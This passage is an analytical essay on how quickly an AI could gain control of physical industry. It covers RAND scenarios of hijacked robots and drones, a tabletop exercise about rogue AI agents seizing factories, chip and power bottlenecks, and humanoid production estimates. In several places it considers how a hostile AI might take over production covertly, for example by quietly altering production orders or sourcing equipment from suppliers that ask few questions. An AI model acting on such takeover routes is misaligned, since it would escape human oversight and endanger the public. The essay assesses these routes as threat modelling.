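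This route to AI control of production fits best with how companies already behave, but it is also slow and visible. People would keep their votes and their legal ownership of the factories for a long time, and could use them if they were worried enough. If AI took over office work well before robots took over manual work, electricians and miners would be among the last people able to stop production by striking. The danger in Kulveit and his colleagues' account is that a strike may never seem worthwhile on any particular day.

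### Could an AI seize machines that are already installed?

Millions of robots are already in use, counting self-driving cars and drones. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that an attacker might one day control large numbers of them by exploiting a weakness that many models share. They are most worried about robots that can move around, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run an advanced AI. A single software update or hack could be enough to put such robots under someone else's control.

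In their worst case, hijacked vehicles and drones carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the roads and railways. The attack would endanger about a million people and disrupt a third of the country's container shipping. If robots had already taken over much of the repair work, too few trained people might be left to restore services.

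All of this is destruction, which is much easier than production. A hijacked lorry only has to work once to block a road, while a factory has to run every day. That requires deliveries of parts and someone to fix the machines, and the staff can cut the power at the switchboard. Most of today's factory robots are arms bolted to the floor that repeat one task, so an AI that seized a car plant would still need most of its workers and suppliers. It might do better to quietly change a few production orders and let everyone believe the instructions came from head office.

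Vermeer and colleagues suggest giving each robot only the abilities its job requires. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. They also propose that robots accept software updates only by cable at an authorised charging station, and ignore wireless signals from anyone but an authorised controller. These measures would make a mass takeover harder. But the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful to buyers, and the team concedes that few, if any, restrictions would come without an economic cost.

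RAND has also looked at how a government might respond if a takeover had already begun. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. The fifty participants, about a third of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played senior officials advising the president. At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories.

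The players spent much of the first half discussing who was to blame, because they wanted to act forcefully against China if it had attacked, but wanted its help in locking down networks if an AI had. In the second half, every group wanted to strike back at the AI but did not know how. Suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players also disagreed about whether to encourage the public to smash dangerous machines, since some might be needed for the recovery.

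They had no quick way to trace the attack and no list of which infrastructure to unplug first. They doubted that the government could shut down selected machines, which belong to many companies and often come from abroad. They also wanted but didn't have a private channel to Beijing, communications that the AI couldn't have compromised, and backup systems for food, finance and health care.

The exercise doesn't show that an AI could seize factories, because its designers wrote that into the story. They also told players to assume that technology and its weaknesses were much as they are today, but gave the AI a success that no AI has had. The exercise is better evidence about how a government might respond. A government can have every legal power to switch off a machine and still not know where it is, who can stop it or what else will fail when it stops.

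### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

Forethought estimates in *The Industrial Explosion* that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replaced the workers. It multiplies three gains: individual workers become twice as productive, organisations run three times as well, and twice as many people do manual work. The product is twelve, which Forethought rounds down to ten.

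Doubling each worker's output is plausible for some jobs. An AI could watch through a camera and talk a beginner through an unfamiliar repair, which might save months of training. It could do much less for a lorry driver who already drives at the speed limit, or for a factory worker whose machine sets the pace. In the closest thing to a direct test so far, Andon Labs had an AI manage a café, and the baristas had to explain to it that the café couldn't cook eggs. Better models will make fewer mistakes like that, but nobody has yet shown that AI management can double workers' output.

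The threefold gain from better organisation looks too high for rich countries. Chad Syverson reports in *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. If the gaps above and below the median are equal in percentage terms, raising a median plant to the 90th percentile would increase its output by only about 40 per cent. Syverson cites gaps of more than five to one in China and India, where the same step would more than double output. Not all of the gap comes from management. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen Indian textile plants free advice from consultants, and productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. An AI would have to run factories much better than today's best managers do to get a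 threefold gain.

It would also need to know things that workers keep to themselves. A reader who commented on Forethought's podcast points out that prices help allocate resources, which a very capable AI could perhaps do without prices, but also reveal what people want and what work they will do for a given wage. An AI can calculate how much wood a table needs much more easily than how much it must pay someone to dig trenches.

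Doubling the number of manual workers would not double output unless machinery also doubled. Economists often assume that each extra one per cent of labour adds 0.6 per cent to output, in which case doubling the workers would raise output by about half. The gain could be larger in a workshop that runs one shift a day and could run three, and close to zero in a chip plant or steelworks that already runs day and night.

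If coaching individual workers raises output by 30 per cent, which is a guess, the lower figures multiply to about 2.7 for rich countries and a little over 4 for countries with wider gaps between plants. Even these totals assume that the gains are separate, but they partly overlap, since running an organisation well includes making sure that workers always have the right instructions and parts. Higher output also needs more ore, electricity and transport. Forethought's tenfold gain is possible if AI manages people far better than anyone does now, but present evidence supports a smaller number.

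A gain of either size would require most of the world's workforce to take directions from AI, which an AI in hiding couldn't arrange. Companies and governments would first have to adopt AI management openly. By then the AI might not need the extra output, because moving a few per cent of the world's steel, motors and electricity from cars to robots would give it a large robot industry without any rise in total production.

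## Which shortages are slowing the construction of data centres?

AI companies are already diverting industry on a large scale, though to build data centres rather than robots. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or roughly 2 per cent of US GDP, and puts worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion. These buyers are rich and in a hurry, and many companies want to sell to them. If the buyers still have to wait, that is good evidence for the speed claim, that industry grows more slowly than software.

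Engineers measure AI data centres by the electricity they draw. A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI tracks AI trends, and its research collection *AI energy use* puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, as much as New York State uses at its peak. The power draw of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Even so, the world's data centres, including those not used for AI, use only about 1.5 per cent of its electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which draws on International Energy Agency figures. The world as a whole has enough electricity, but developers are short of the machines that make chips and memory, and of ways to bring a great deal of power to one place.

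### Chips, packaging and memory

Every leading AI chip still passes through TSMC's factories, according to a market analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). The company's managers say demand remains far above what they can supply, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026).

TSMC is spending heavily to catch up. On its October earnings call, the company said it would invest $60 billion to $64 billion this year and had nearly twenty factories under construction (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the call). It has just decided to build another factory in Tainan for its 3-nanometre chips and expects volume production there in the first half of 2028. Builders have finished its second Arizona factory, but workers are still installing the equipment, and production won't start until the third quarter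 of 2027.

Much of that equipment is hard to get. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Before it could open a second assembly line, its suppliers would have to expand, and some of them, such as the German mirror maker Zeiss, have no real rivals either. TSMC said on the call that equipment was in short supply and that it now plans capacity with its suppliers well in advance. It is also converting machines used for an older generation of chips to make 3-nanometre ones, which is quicker than building a factory but leaves less capacity for the older chips.

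Once a processor has been printed, a manufacturer has to join it to stacks of fast memory in a single package, through thousands of tiny connections. Several companies do this, but the largest packages are difficult to make. TSMC makes packages five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, doesn't think anyone else can yet do so in volume. New packaging lines can also take years to set up. In December 2024, the US government finalised its support for a plant in Indiana that will package memory for the Korean company SK Hynix. SK Hynix expects volume production to begin in the third quarter of 2029, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026).

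Memory may be the longest-lasting shortage. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most memory chips. Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group, said in March that adding production takes at least four to five years and that supply would fall more than 20 per cent short through 2030 (Digital Watch, *Memory chip shortage could last until 2030, SK chairman warns*, 2026). SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects 2027 to be the industry's worst year ever for supply (Yang and Li, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst memory shortage in 2027*, Reuters). In August he said the shortage would last until the end of 2030.

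These forecasts come from people who sell memory, and a customer who fears a long shortage may pay more or sign a longer contract. But the high prices are real. Samsung has forecast that its third-quarter operating profit will be more than 780 per cent higher than a year earlier. Memory makers also have a reason to build cautiously, since a factory started during a boom may open after prices have fallen.

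### How does a gigawatt site get its power?

A developer who wants grid power applies to the local utility, usually the only one available. The utility and the grid operator then study whether the existing power stations and lines could serve the site on the worst day of the year, even if a large power station or line failed. If not, somebody has to build more. The developer may have to provide a large financial guarantee or promise to pay for electricity even if it goes unused.

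Next, the utility orders the equipment. High-voltage lines bring power to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage and circuit breakers cut the supply if there is a fault. More transformers inside the site lower the voltage again before the power reaches the servers. Engineers test each part and usually switch the site on in stages. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips use only about 40 per cent of the power. The rest goes to cooling, other parts of the servers and losses along the way.

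A signed agreement with a utility doesn't guarantee that power will arrive on time. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, describe utilities that agree to supply, say, 500 megawatts in 2027 and later delay to 2029 because they can't get the transformers or breakers sooner. The authors work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the AI industry. They put the lead time for gas turbines, and for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid, at three to four years, up from about eighteen months.

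Many companies make large transformers, but they usually design each one for a particular site. Workers wind the copper coils largely by hand and then dry the insulation for days, so expanding a factory's output takes more skilled people as well as more space. The three main makers of the largest gas turbines are GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi. The blades have to survive gas that would melt them if they weren't cooled, and few foundries can cast them.

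New power stations are therefore slow to arrive. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the US will add only about 15 gigawatts a year of capacity that grid operators can count on at times of greatest need. Solar panels add little to this total because they all stop producing at night. In their model, America's spare capacity runs out by 2027. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, has already fallen about 6.5 gigawatts short of its reserve target for 2027–28.

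The wait varies widely by place. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited in ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*, says new long-distance power lines are five to ten years away. In China, by contrast, the technology analyst Rui Ma found on a tour of AI centres that people treated power as a "solved problem" (Fortune (2025)).

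In Texas, the queue for grid connections has become a political matter. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to join the grid run by ERCOT, which covers most of the state, before any more could go ahead. His letter cited requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and data centres accounted for roughly 90 per cent of new requests, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

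The pause does not apply to data centres already under construction with approval to connect, to those that generate all their own power, or to parts of Texas outside the ERCOT grid, according to the radio station KWBU (2026). ERCOT is checking 250 to 300 large users in its first group. They won't move forward until mid-December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. In *Texas Data Center Review Delays Batch Zero*, the lawyers Lahoti and Suazo (2026) say that developers increasingly have to ask how much grid power they need as well as whether they can connect.

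### What does it cost to avoid the queue?

Developers usually get around a grid queue with behind-the-meter power, which a site generates for its own use without passing it through the public grid. Most burn natural gas in turbines or piston engines, or use fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. Some sites have no grid connection, while others generate their own power until the utility is ready and then keep the generators as backup.

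*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, puts the cost of a power plant for a separate one-gigawatt site at about $5 billion. An older estimate in Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gives $10 billion for the data centre and $20 billion for its chips, so the plant would add about a sixth to the total cost. Data centres have become more expensive since then, so the proportion is probably smaller now.

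Holbrook and colleagues calculate that an AI company could earn back the power plant's cost in 20 days, because a gigawatt of computing can bring in $100 billion a year. The calculation assumes today's best prices and leaves out the cost of the chips, so the whole site would take longer to pay for itself. But even with a tenth of that revenue, the company would earn back the plant's cost in six months, so a developer facing a grid queue of several years would still have good reason to buy generators.

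Generators have also been easier to buy than the turbine backlog suggests. Turbine makers have no free places in their order books until after 2030, but buyers have turned to piston engines. The number of manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres has risen from 12 to 22 in a year. OpenAI is about to open a site in Texas that runs on more than five hundred gas engines. Buyers in a hurry can also pay for someone else's place in the turbine queue, which in one case added 46 per cent to the turbine's original price once all costs were included.

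Data centres that generate their own power need permits and a fuel supply as well as generators, as Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows. Its developers applied in November 2025 to run gas turbines whose emissions would fall just below the level that requires a longer federal review. State officials doubted that they could enforce such a tight limit, and the public sent in about 7,155 comments. In April the developers switched from the turbines to fuel cells, which should emit about 92 per cent less nitrogen oxide. The state's Supreme Court halted the new permit proceedings in August. The gas pipeline was also due that month, but its builder still had no approved route, and Holbrook and colleagues don't expect gas before April or May 2027.

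A site that leaves the grid also can't rely on the grid's other generators to absorb swings in demand or to cover for equipment under maintenance. Chips training an AI model tend to start and stop work together. At xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which strained the turbines' shafts, so the company had to install large batteries. One common type of gas engine needs its cylinder heads overhauled after about two and a half years of nearly constant use.

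### Do the shortages cap growth or only raise its price?

CSIS calls electricity the "binding constraint" on American computing. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) argues that the US will probably supply enough. Energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into use in 122 days. Ostrovsky also suggests that data centres could cut back at times of peak demand. If this reduced their annual energy use by 0.25 per cent, the grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. He accepts that this is technically difficult, since data centres would otherwise be doing it already.

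CSIS and Epoch AI disagree less than they seem to. CSIS says that developers care far more about how soon they can get power than about its price. Such developers will pay for engines if the utility is slow. CSIS is probably right that the grid is holding up many American sites, but Epoch AI's argument is stronger when power from any source is counted. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* likewise argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but has trouble getting it to them.

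TSMC would lose a lot of money if it built factories for chips that its customers couldn't power, so it sent its own teams to check on construction and power at American data centres. It told investors on an earnings call that the results were good. TSMC has an interest in sounding confident, but it is also about to spend tens of billions of dollars on the assumption that the power will be available.

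Spending more has done less to relieve the shortages of chips and memory. A buyer can replace a turbine with a row of piston engines, but no other manufacturer can quickly take over from TSMC, and a processor is useless without memory. For the next year or two, higher prices will mostly determine who gets the existing supply. Wei told investors that expensive components were hurting sales of consumer goods. AI companies can outbid phone makers, but only a limited amount of supply can be diverted this way, and after that they have to wait for new factories.

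A long lead time doesn't necessarily prevent fast growth, because buyers can order early. If a company wants its generator deliveries to double every year and each generator takes four years to arrive, it has to order sixteen times as many today as it receives today. That is a risky bet on future demand, but it would work if manufacturers could expand that fast. Most can't. INNIO, a large maker of gas engines, expects to grow from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about 10 in 2030. That is roughly 23 per cent a year, or doubling in a little over three years, while the power that data centres need has been doubling every year. New manufacturers have so far made up much of the difference for engines, but nobody has done so for the chips TSMC makes.

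Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware also becomes about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. If the power supply doubles in a year as well, computing capacity grows 2.8-fold. With no additional power, companies could still double their computing capacity about every two years by continually replacing their chips with the latest ones. That would require a great many new chips, however, so the power shortage would make the chip shortage worse.

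Announcements are a poor guide to how fast data centres are being built. OpenAI's Stargate project plans more than 9 gigawatts in the US by 2029 and had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, though most of the project isn't late yet. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders for on-site AI power, against about 3 gigawatts of American computing that will be running on such power by the end of the year. Permits are an even weaker sign of progress than orders. One developer in Texas paid $900 for a permit to build a 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant and received it within a month, without having to show that it had a customer or any equipment.

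But the growth is real. The size of the largest site has kept doubling every ten months, even as lead times for turbines and transformers grew. The shortages have made data centres more expensive and delayed many of them, but the industry has still grown extremely fast. The shortages therefore support the speed claim less strongly than the lead times alone would suggest. However, the growth so far doesn't show that it could continue for long, because data centres started from a small share of the world's electricity and industry.

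### What if other people wanted to stop the buyer?

AI companies have got round the power shortage with help from sellers who stood to profit. Engine makers expanded their factories to supply them, and speculators sold them places in the turbine queue. Some governments also helped. xAI built its Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee and put the power plant across the border in Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to a year without an air permit, then approved a permanent plant. These examples don't show what would happen if sellers and governments wanted the buyer to fail.

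Even mild opposition has had some effect. The objectors to Project Jupiter didn't control its gas or generators, but they, cautious officials and a court have together delayed it for months. Abbott stopped approvals across most of Texas with a letter, but he wasn't trying to keep AI companies from getting power, and the letter didn't apply to sites with their own generators. Anyone who wanted to cut off a site would have to deal with its engines and gas supply as well as its grid connection.

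A hostile AI with plenty of money might still find one engine maker among 22 that asked few questions, or buy engines second-hand. It would have much more trouble getting advanced chips, because TSMC has no comparable rival. AI companies' experience doesn't show whether TSMC would recognise such a customer, or whether governments would make it refuse the order, because TSMC has so far been trying to sell those companies as many chips as it can make.

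## How quickly could useful robots be manufactured in large numbers?

An AI could do without human maintenance workers only if it had robots to replace them, and those robots would have to be built from motors, gears and sensors. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, factories could be making a few million humanoids (robots with roughly human bodies) a year within about three years of the surge in demand.

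They approached the question in two ways. First they took present growth rates and looked at how much other industries had sped up when a war or another shock created sudden demand. Then they worked out what factories, workers and parts a much larger robot industry would need, and which would run out first. They assumed money was no obstacle and that ordinary human engineers and managers would run the expansion. Their starting figures covered five kinds of robot.

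| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière warn against relying on this trend. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. They trust the quadruped trend more, because companies already use quadrupeds for inspection and security.

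Humanoid output has grown almost as fast in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same 2025 total as Denain and Rivière. The firm's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of this year. Manufacturers shipped over 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese news report on Counterpoint's data. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times last year's, which implies a doubling time of about seven months.

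Other counts differ widely. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, found that only about 7,000 humanoids were sold in 2025 (The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, 2026). The IFR excludes consumer and military robots and counts only humanoids that work autonomously. For the first half of 2026, a research firm counted 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026), while a Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone (Global Times, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). The largest maker, AgiBot, says it had built 20,000 robots in total by September (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). The growth is clearly rapid, but the totals could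 be wrong by a factor of two.

### Which part would run out first?

Denain and Rivière compared the number of each part that a humanoid needs with the number made worldwide each year. Most parts are plentiful. Manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1 per cent of them. Precision reducers are the scarcest parts.

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a set of gears between the motor and the joint that trades speed for force, as the lowest gear on a bicycle does, so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. Designers use planetary reducers in joints that bear a lot of weight, such as the thighs, and often cycloidal reducers in the elbows. Strain wave reducers are more compact and suit wrists and fingers.

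The world makes about 3 million planetary gear reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six per robot. It also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, which at four per robot gives the same limit. If humanoid sales kept doubling every seven months, they would reach this ceiling in about two years. In practice the ceiling is lower, because makers of industrial robot arms will keep buying the same kinds of reducers.

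The calculation assumes a fairly simple robot without very nimble hands. Tesla's current humanoid has about fifty actuators (motors with their gearing) in each hand. Denain and Rivière think that if much of the industry copied such designs, each robot might need three times as many reducers. At eighteen planetary reducers per robot, the same 3 million would supply only about 167,000 humanoids. Dexterous robots may therefore be harder to mass-produce as well as to program.

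Reducers are much easier to make than chips because their gears need to be accurate only to micrometres, not nanometres, and the factories don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on present plans, which would support 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year. They think a surge in demand could raise it ten- to thirtyfold. Over three years, that means multiplying output by 2.2 to 3.1 each year, which is fast but has wartime precedents. Other parts would run short, though. Existing supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure the force and position of a joint, would support only about 1.25 million humanoids a year. The motors also need rare-earth magnets, which a government could withhold.

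Robot makers would need new factories too. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if funding is unlimited. Ten to twelve months is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but a company that already has a car plant can convert it in six to ten months. Output couldn't rise much above its existing trend until the first of these factories opened.

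One estimate of the floor space the industry would need is based on RoboFab, Agility Robotics' 70,000-square-foot humanoid factory. RoboFab produces perhaps 150 to 500 robots a year, but Agility's target is 10,000. If factories achieved 60 per cent of that target for the same floor space, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, roughly equivalent to twenty large Tesla plants. Building these factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. At RoboFab's present output, the same ten million robots would need at least 1.4 billion square feet. The 110 million figure is still reasonable, because car factories already make about as many vehicles per square foot, but no humanoid factory has yet come close to that rate.

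Chinese companies made more than 97 per cent of the humanoids in the count WAM reports. Their suppliers and customers are often in the same industrial districts, which helps them improve parts quickly. China's large share of production also means the Chinese government could interrupt most of the world's supply of humanoids.

### How fast did industries grow in wartime?

When the Second World War suddenly raised demand, annual growth in American fighter aircraft production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. For American tanks, the rate rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold, and for Soviet tanks from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. American synthetic rubber output, which started from almost nothing, went from barely growing to multiplying by 4.65 each year. Even with government money and wartime urgency, the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build.

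Denain and Rivière divide the growth rate after a demand shock by the rate before it, and find that shocks typically multiplied growth by 1.4 to 2.2. In their scenario for robots, demand surges at the end of 2027, when manufacturers are making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year. The shock raises this to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold, so after three years output is between about 9 million and 34 million a year, which they round to between 10 million and 30 million.

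The top of that range is doubtful. It needs output to grow more than fivefold a year for three years, faster than any of the wartime industries grew, including synthetic rubber. Those industries mostly started from slow growth and had a lot of room to speed up, whereas humanoid makers are already expanding quickly. Robot companies also can't order other manufacturers to build robots, the way a wartime government can order car makers to build tanks. However, a robot that could replace a human worker might be worth far more to buyers than any product in the comparison.

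Denain and Rivière's own estimates for the end of 2030 are lower, because they allow for the time needed to build factories and expand the supply of reducers. They consider 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 million to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would need unusual luck and probably simple hands. Their central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 million to 15 million a year. Drones could reach 100 million to 200 million a year, since workshops can make them without special factories, as workshops in Ukraine have done.

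Market forecasts that don't assume a surge are much lower. IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million. Denain and Rivière don't predict when a surge will come, because that depends on when robots become useful. A five-year delay in the robots' software or hands would matter more than the difference between Chinese and American building schedules.

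Denain and Rivière also leave out two things that could speed up production. The first is capable robots helping to assemble more robots, build factories and make parts. They expect this to matter only after the first few waves of production, because the first robots have to be made without such help. The second is an advanced AI managing the expansion, which might design a robot that needed fewer reducers or find the faults in a new production line sooner. Forethought expects much larger gains from AI-directed workers, followed by factories that reproduce themselves. Denain and Rivière's figures are therefore best read as estimates of what people could achieve without that help, and production could exceed them if an AI managed industry well.

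### Can robots learn to use their hands?

Robots that can't do the necessary manual work would not keep a power station running, however many were built. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose doubts came up in Cotra and Lee's debate, thinks today's humanoids are far from able to do most manual jobs. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that companies are collecting the wrong data. Tesla and Figure, an American robot maker, planned to teach robots mainly with videos of people working, which don't record what the people's hands feel.

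Each human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 at each fingertip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long.

Brooks also argues that AI could learn language and vision from huge amounts of data because engineers already had good ways to record and store the important information. They had spent decades building telephones and cameras for human ears and eyes, and writing already recorded language. Nobody has an equivalent technology for touch. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

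The match experiment doesn't fully support Brooks. The woman lit the match with numb fingertips, and taking four times as long is not unusual for a robot. A robot with only cameras would be worse off than she was, because she had a lifetime of practice with touch and could still sense force in her muscles. But she had also learnt to rely on touch before losing it, while the robot would never have had it. When readers made the usual reply that robots can have different senses from people, Brooks answered that he was only arguing that ordinary cameras would not be enough.

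His ten-year figure is a rough forecast, based on a rule of thumb about how long robots take to get from the laboratory to profitable use. He also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, has the opposite interest. In March 2025 he called making robots useful a "few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American.

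City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) reports that AgiBot's hand-making division has since introduced a hand that it says can sense touch across its whole surface, and that the division has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands of various kinds. The new hand partly answers Brooks's complaint about sensors, but not yet his complaint about data, because a robot still has to learn what the signals mean. Brooks also says that no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

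### What paid work do humanoids do?

Most of the humanoids that companies bought in 2026 do not make or repair anything. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, research and the collection of training data accounted for more than 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of the year. About 19 per cent went to jobs such as guiding visitors and serving customers. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots. The firm behind WAM's figures says that over 70 per cent went to "industrial and commercial applications", but a robot that greets visitors at a theme park could count as commercial.

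Growth since then has come mainly from service jobs. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at one Chinese theme park company by the end of the year, and Galbot's robots have begun working daily in pharmacies. A Counterpoint analyst quoted by IT之家 says factory and warehouse projects are still proofs of concept. Carmakers typically have fewer than a hundred humanoids in a plant, and often fewer than ten, according to the IFR's secretary general.

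In one of the better-documented trials, Figure's humanoids worked ten-hour shifts at BMW and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid robots in factories*. That is about one part every 50 seconds. The robots did the same task throughout, and the trial lasted fewer hours than a full-time employee works in a year.

*Where Autonomy Works*, an earlier Epoch AI report by Rivière and Denain (2026), describes how the Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs. The connectors are on flexible cables, which are hard for robots to handle because they twist and sag. CATL claims 99 per cent reliability at human speed. If that is right and the robots save more than they cost, Brooks's forecast was too pessimistic for at least one job. The Chinese robot maker Unitree already makes a profit from selling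 humanoids, but that doesn't show that its customers profit from using them.

Rivière and Denain mainly question whether robots can cope with objects and places they haven't seen before. Companies usually train a robot for one task in one setting and film it there. Physical Intelligence, an American company, showed a robot unlocking a door with a key, but didn't show it using a different lock. The company's robots succeeded about half the time across a set of difficult household tasks.

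Small differences in reliability also matter a lot. Figure claimed 95 per cent accuracy for a humanoid that sorted packages for an hour. If a robot handles 300 packages an hour, 95 per cent accuracy means fifteen mistakes an hour, while 99.9 per cent means about one every three hours. One person could look after many more robots at the higher accuracy. Errors also add up in longer jobs. If each step of a twenty-step repair succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole repair succeeds only 82 per cent of the time, unless the robot can correct its own mistakes.

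Annual output is a poor measure of how much work robots could do. Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, though they might work twenty hours a day. Each robot would then do two to seven hours of human work a day, so ten million of them would replace between 2.5 million and 8 million people working eight-hour days. That assumes the robots can do the job and rarely break. If factories make a million robots a year and each lasts five years, the number in service eventually levels off at five million, because all new robots then go to replacing those that fail. If each lasts six months, the number levels off at half a million.

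### Does the work need a humanoid body?

Most automation uses machines that look nothing like people. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) counts more than 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025, 11 per cent more than in 2024. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics (IFR, 2026). Rivière and Denain conclude that the humanoid form is rarely best for industrial work. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, an arm on a wheeled base, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people can. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

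Brooks agrees. He expects that in fifteen years there will be plenty of robots that people call humanoids, but that many will have wheels instead of feet and simple grippers or suction cups instead of fingers. Wheels would also make them safer. Today's walking robots use powerful motors to balance, and a robot twice as tall needs about eight times as much energy, so he advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized one.

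A shortage of humanoids would therefore not stop AI companies from automating much of a chip plant or a warehouse. They could also order more arms quickly. Installations are growing slowly because present demand is modest, and the IFR expects only 806,000 in 2029. If a surge cut the doubling time to 10–16 months, as Denain and Rivière think possible for established kinds of robot, annual output would rise from 600,000 to about 3–7 million in three years. However, these arms would compete with humanoids for reducers.

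Specialised machines work best where engineers can arrange the building around them and keep everything in a fixed place. They are much less useful on a construction site or in a flooded substation, where the layout changes and a fault may be new to everyone. An AI with only such machines could automate most of a power company but would still depend on its electricians.

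## How fast could fully automated industry grow, given energy and minerals?

Suppose engineers fix the problems with robots' hands and software, so that machines can do every job in a mine, a steelworks or a power company, including the electrician's. A shortage of workers would no longer limit industry's growth, because factories could make more robots. Growth would then depend on how fast machines and buildings could produce more of both.

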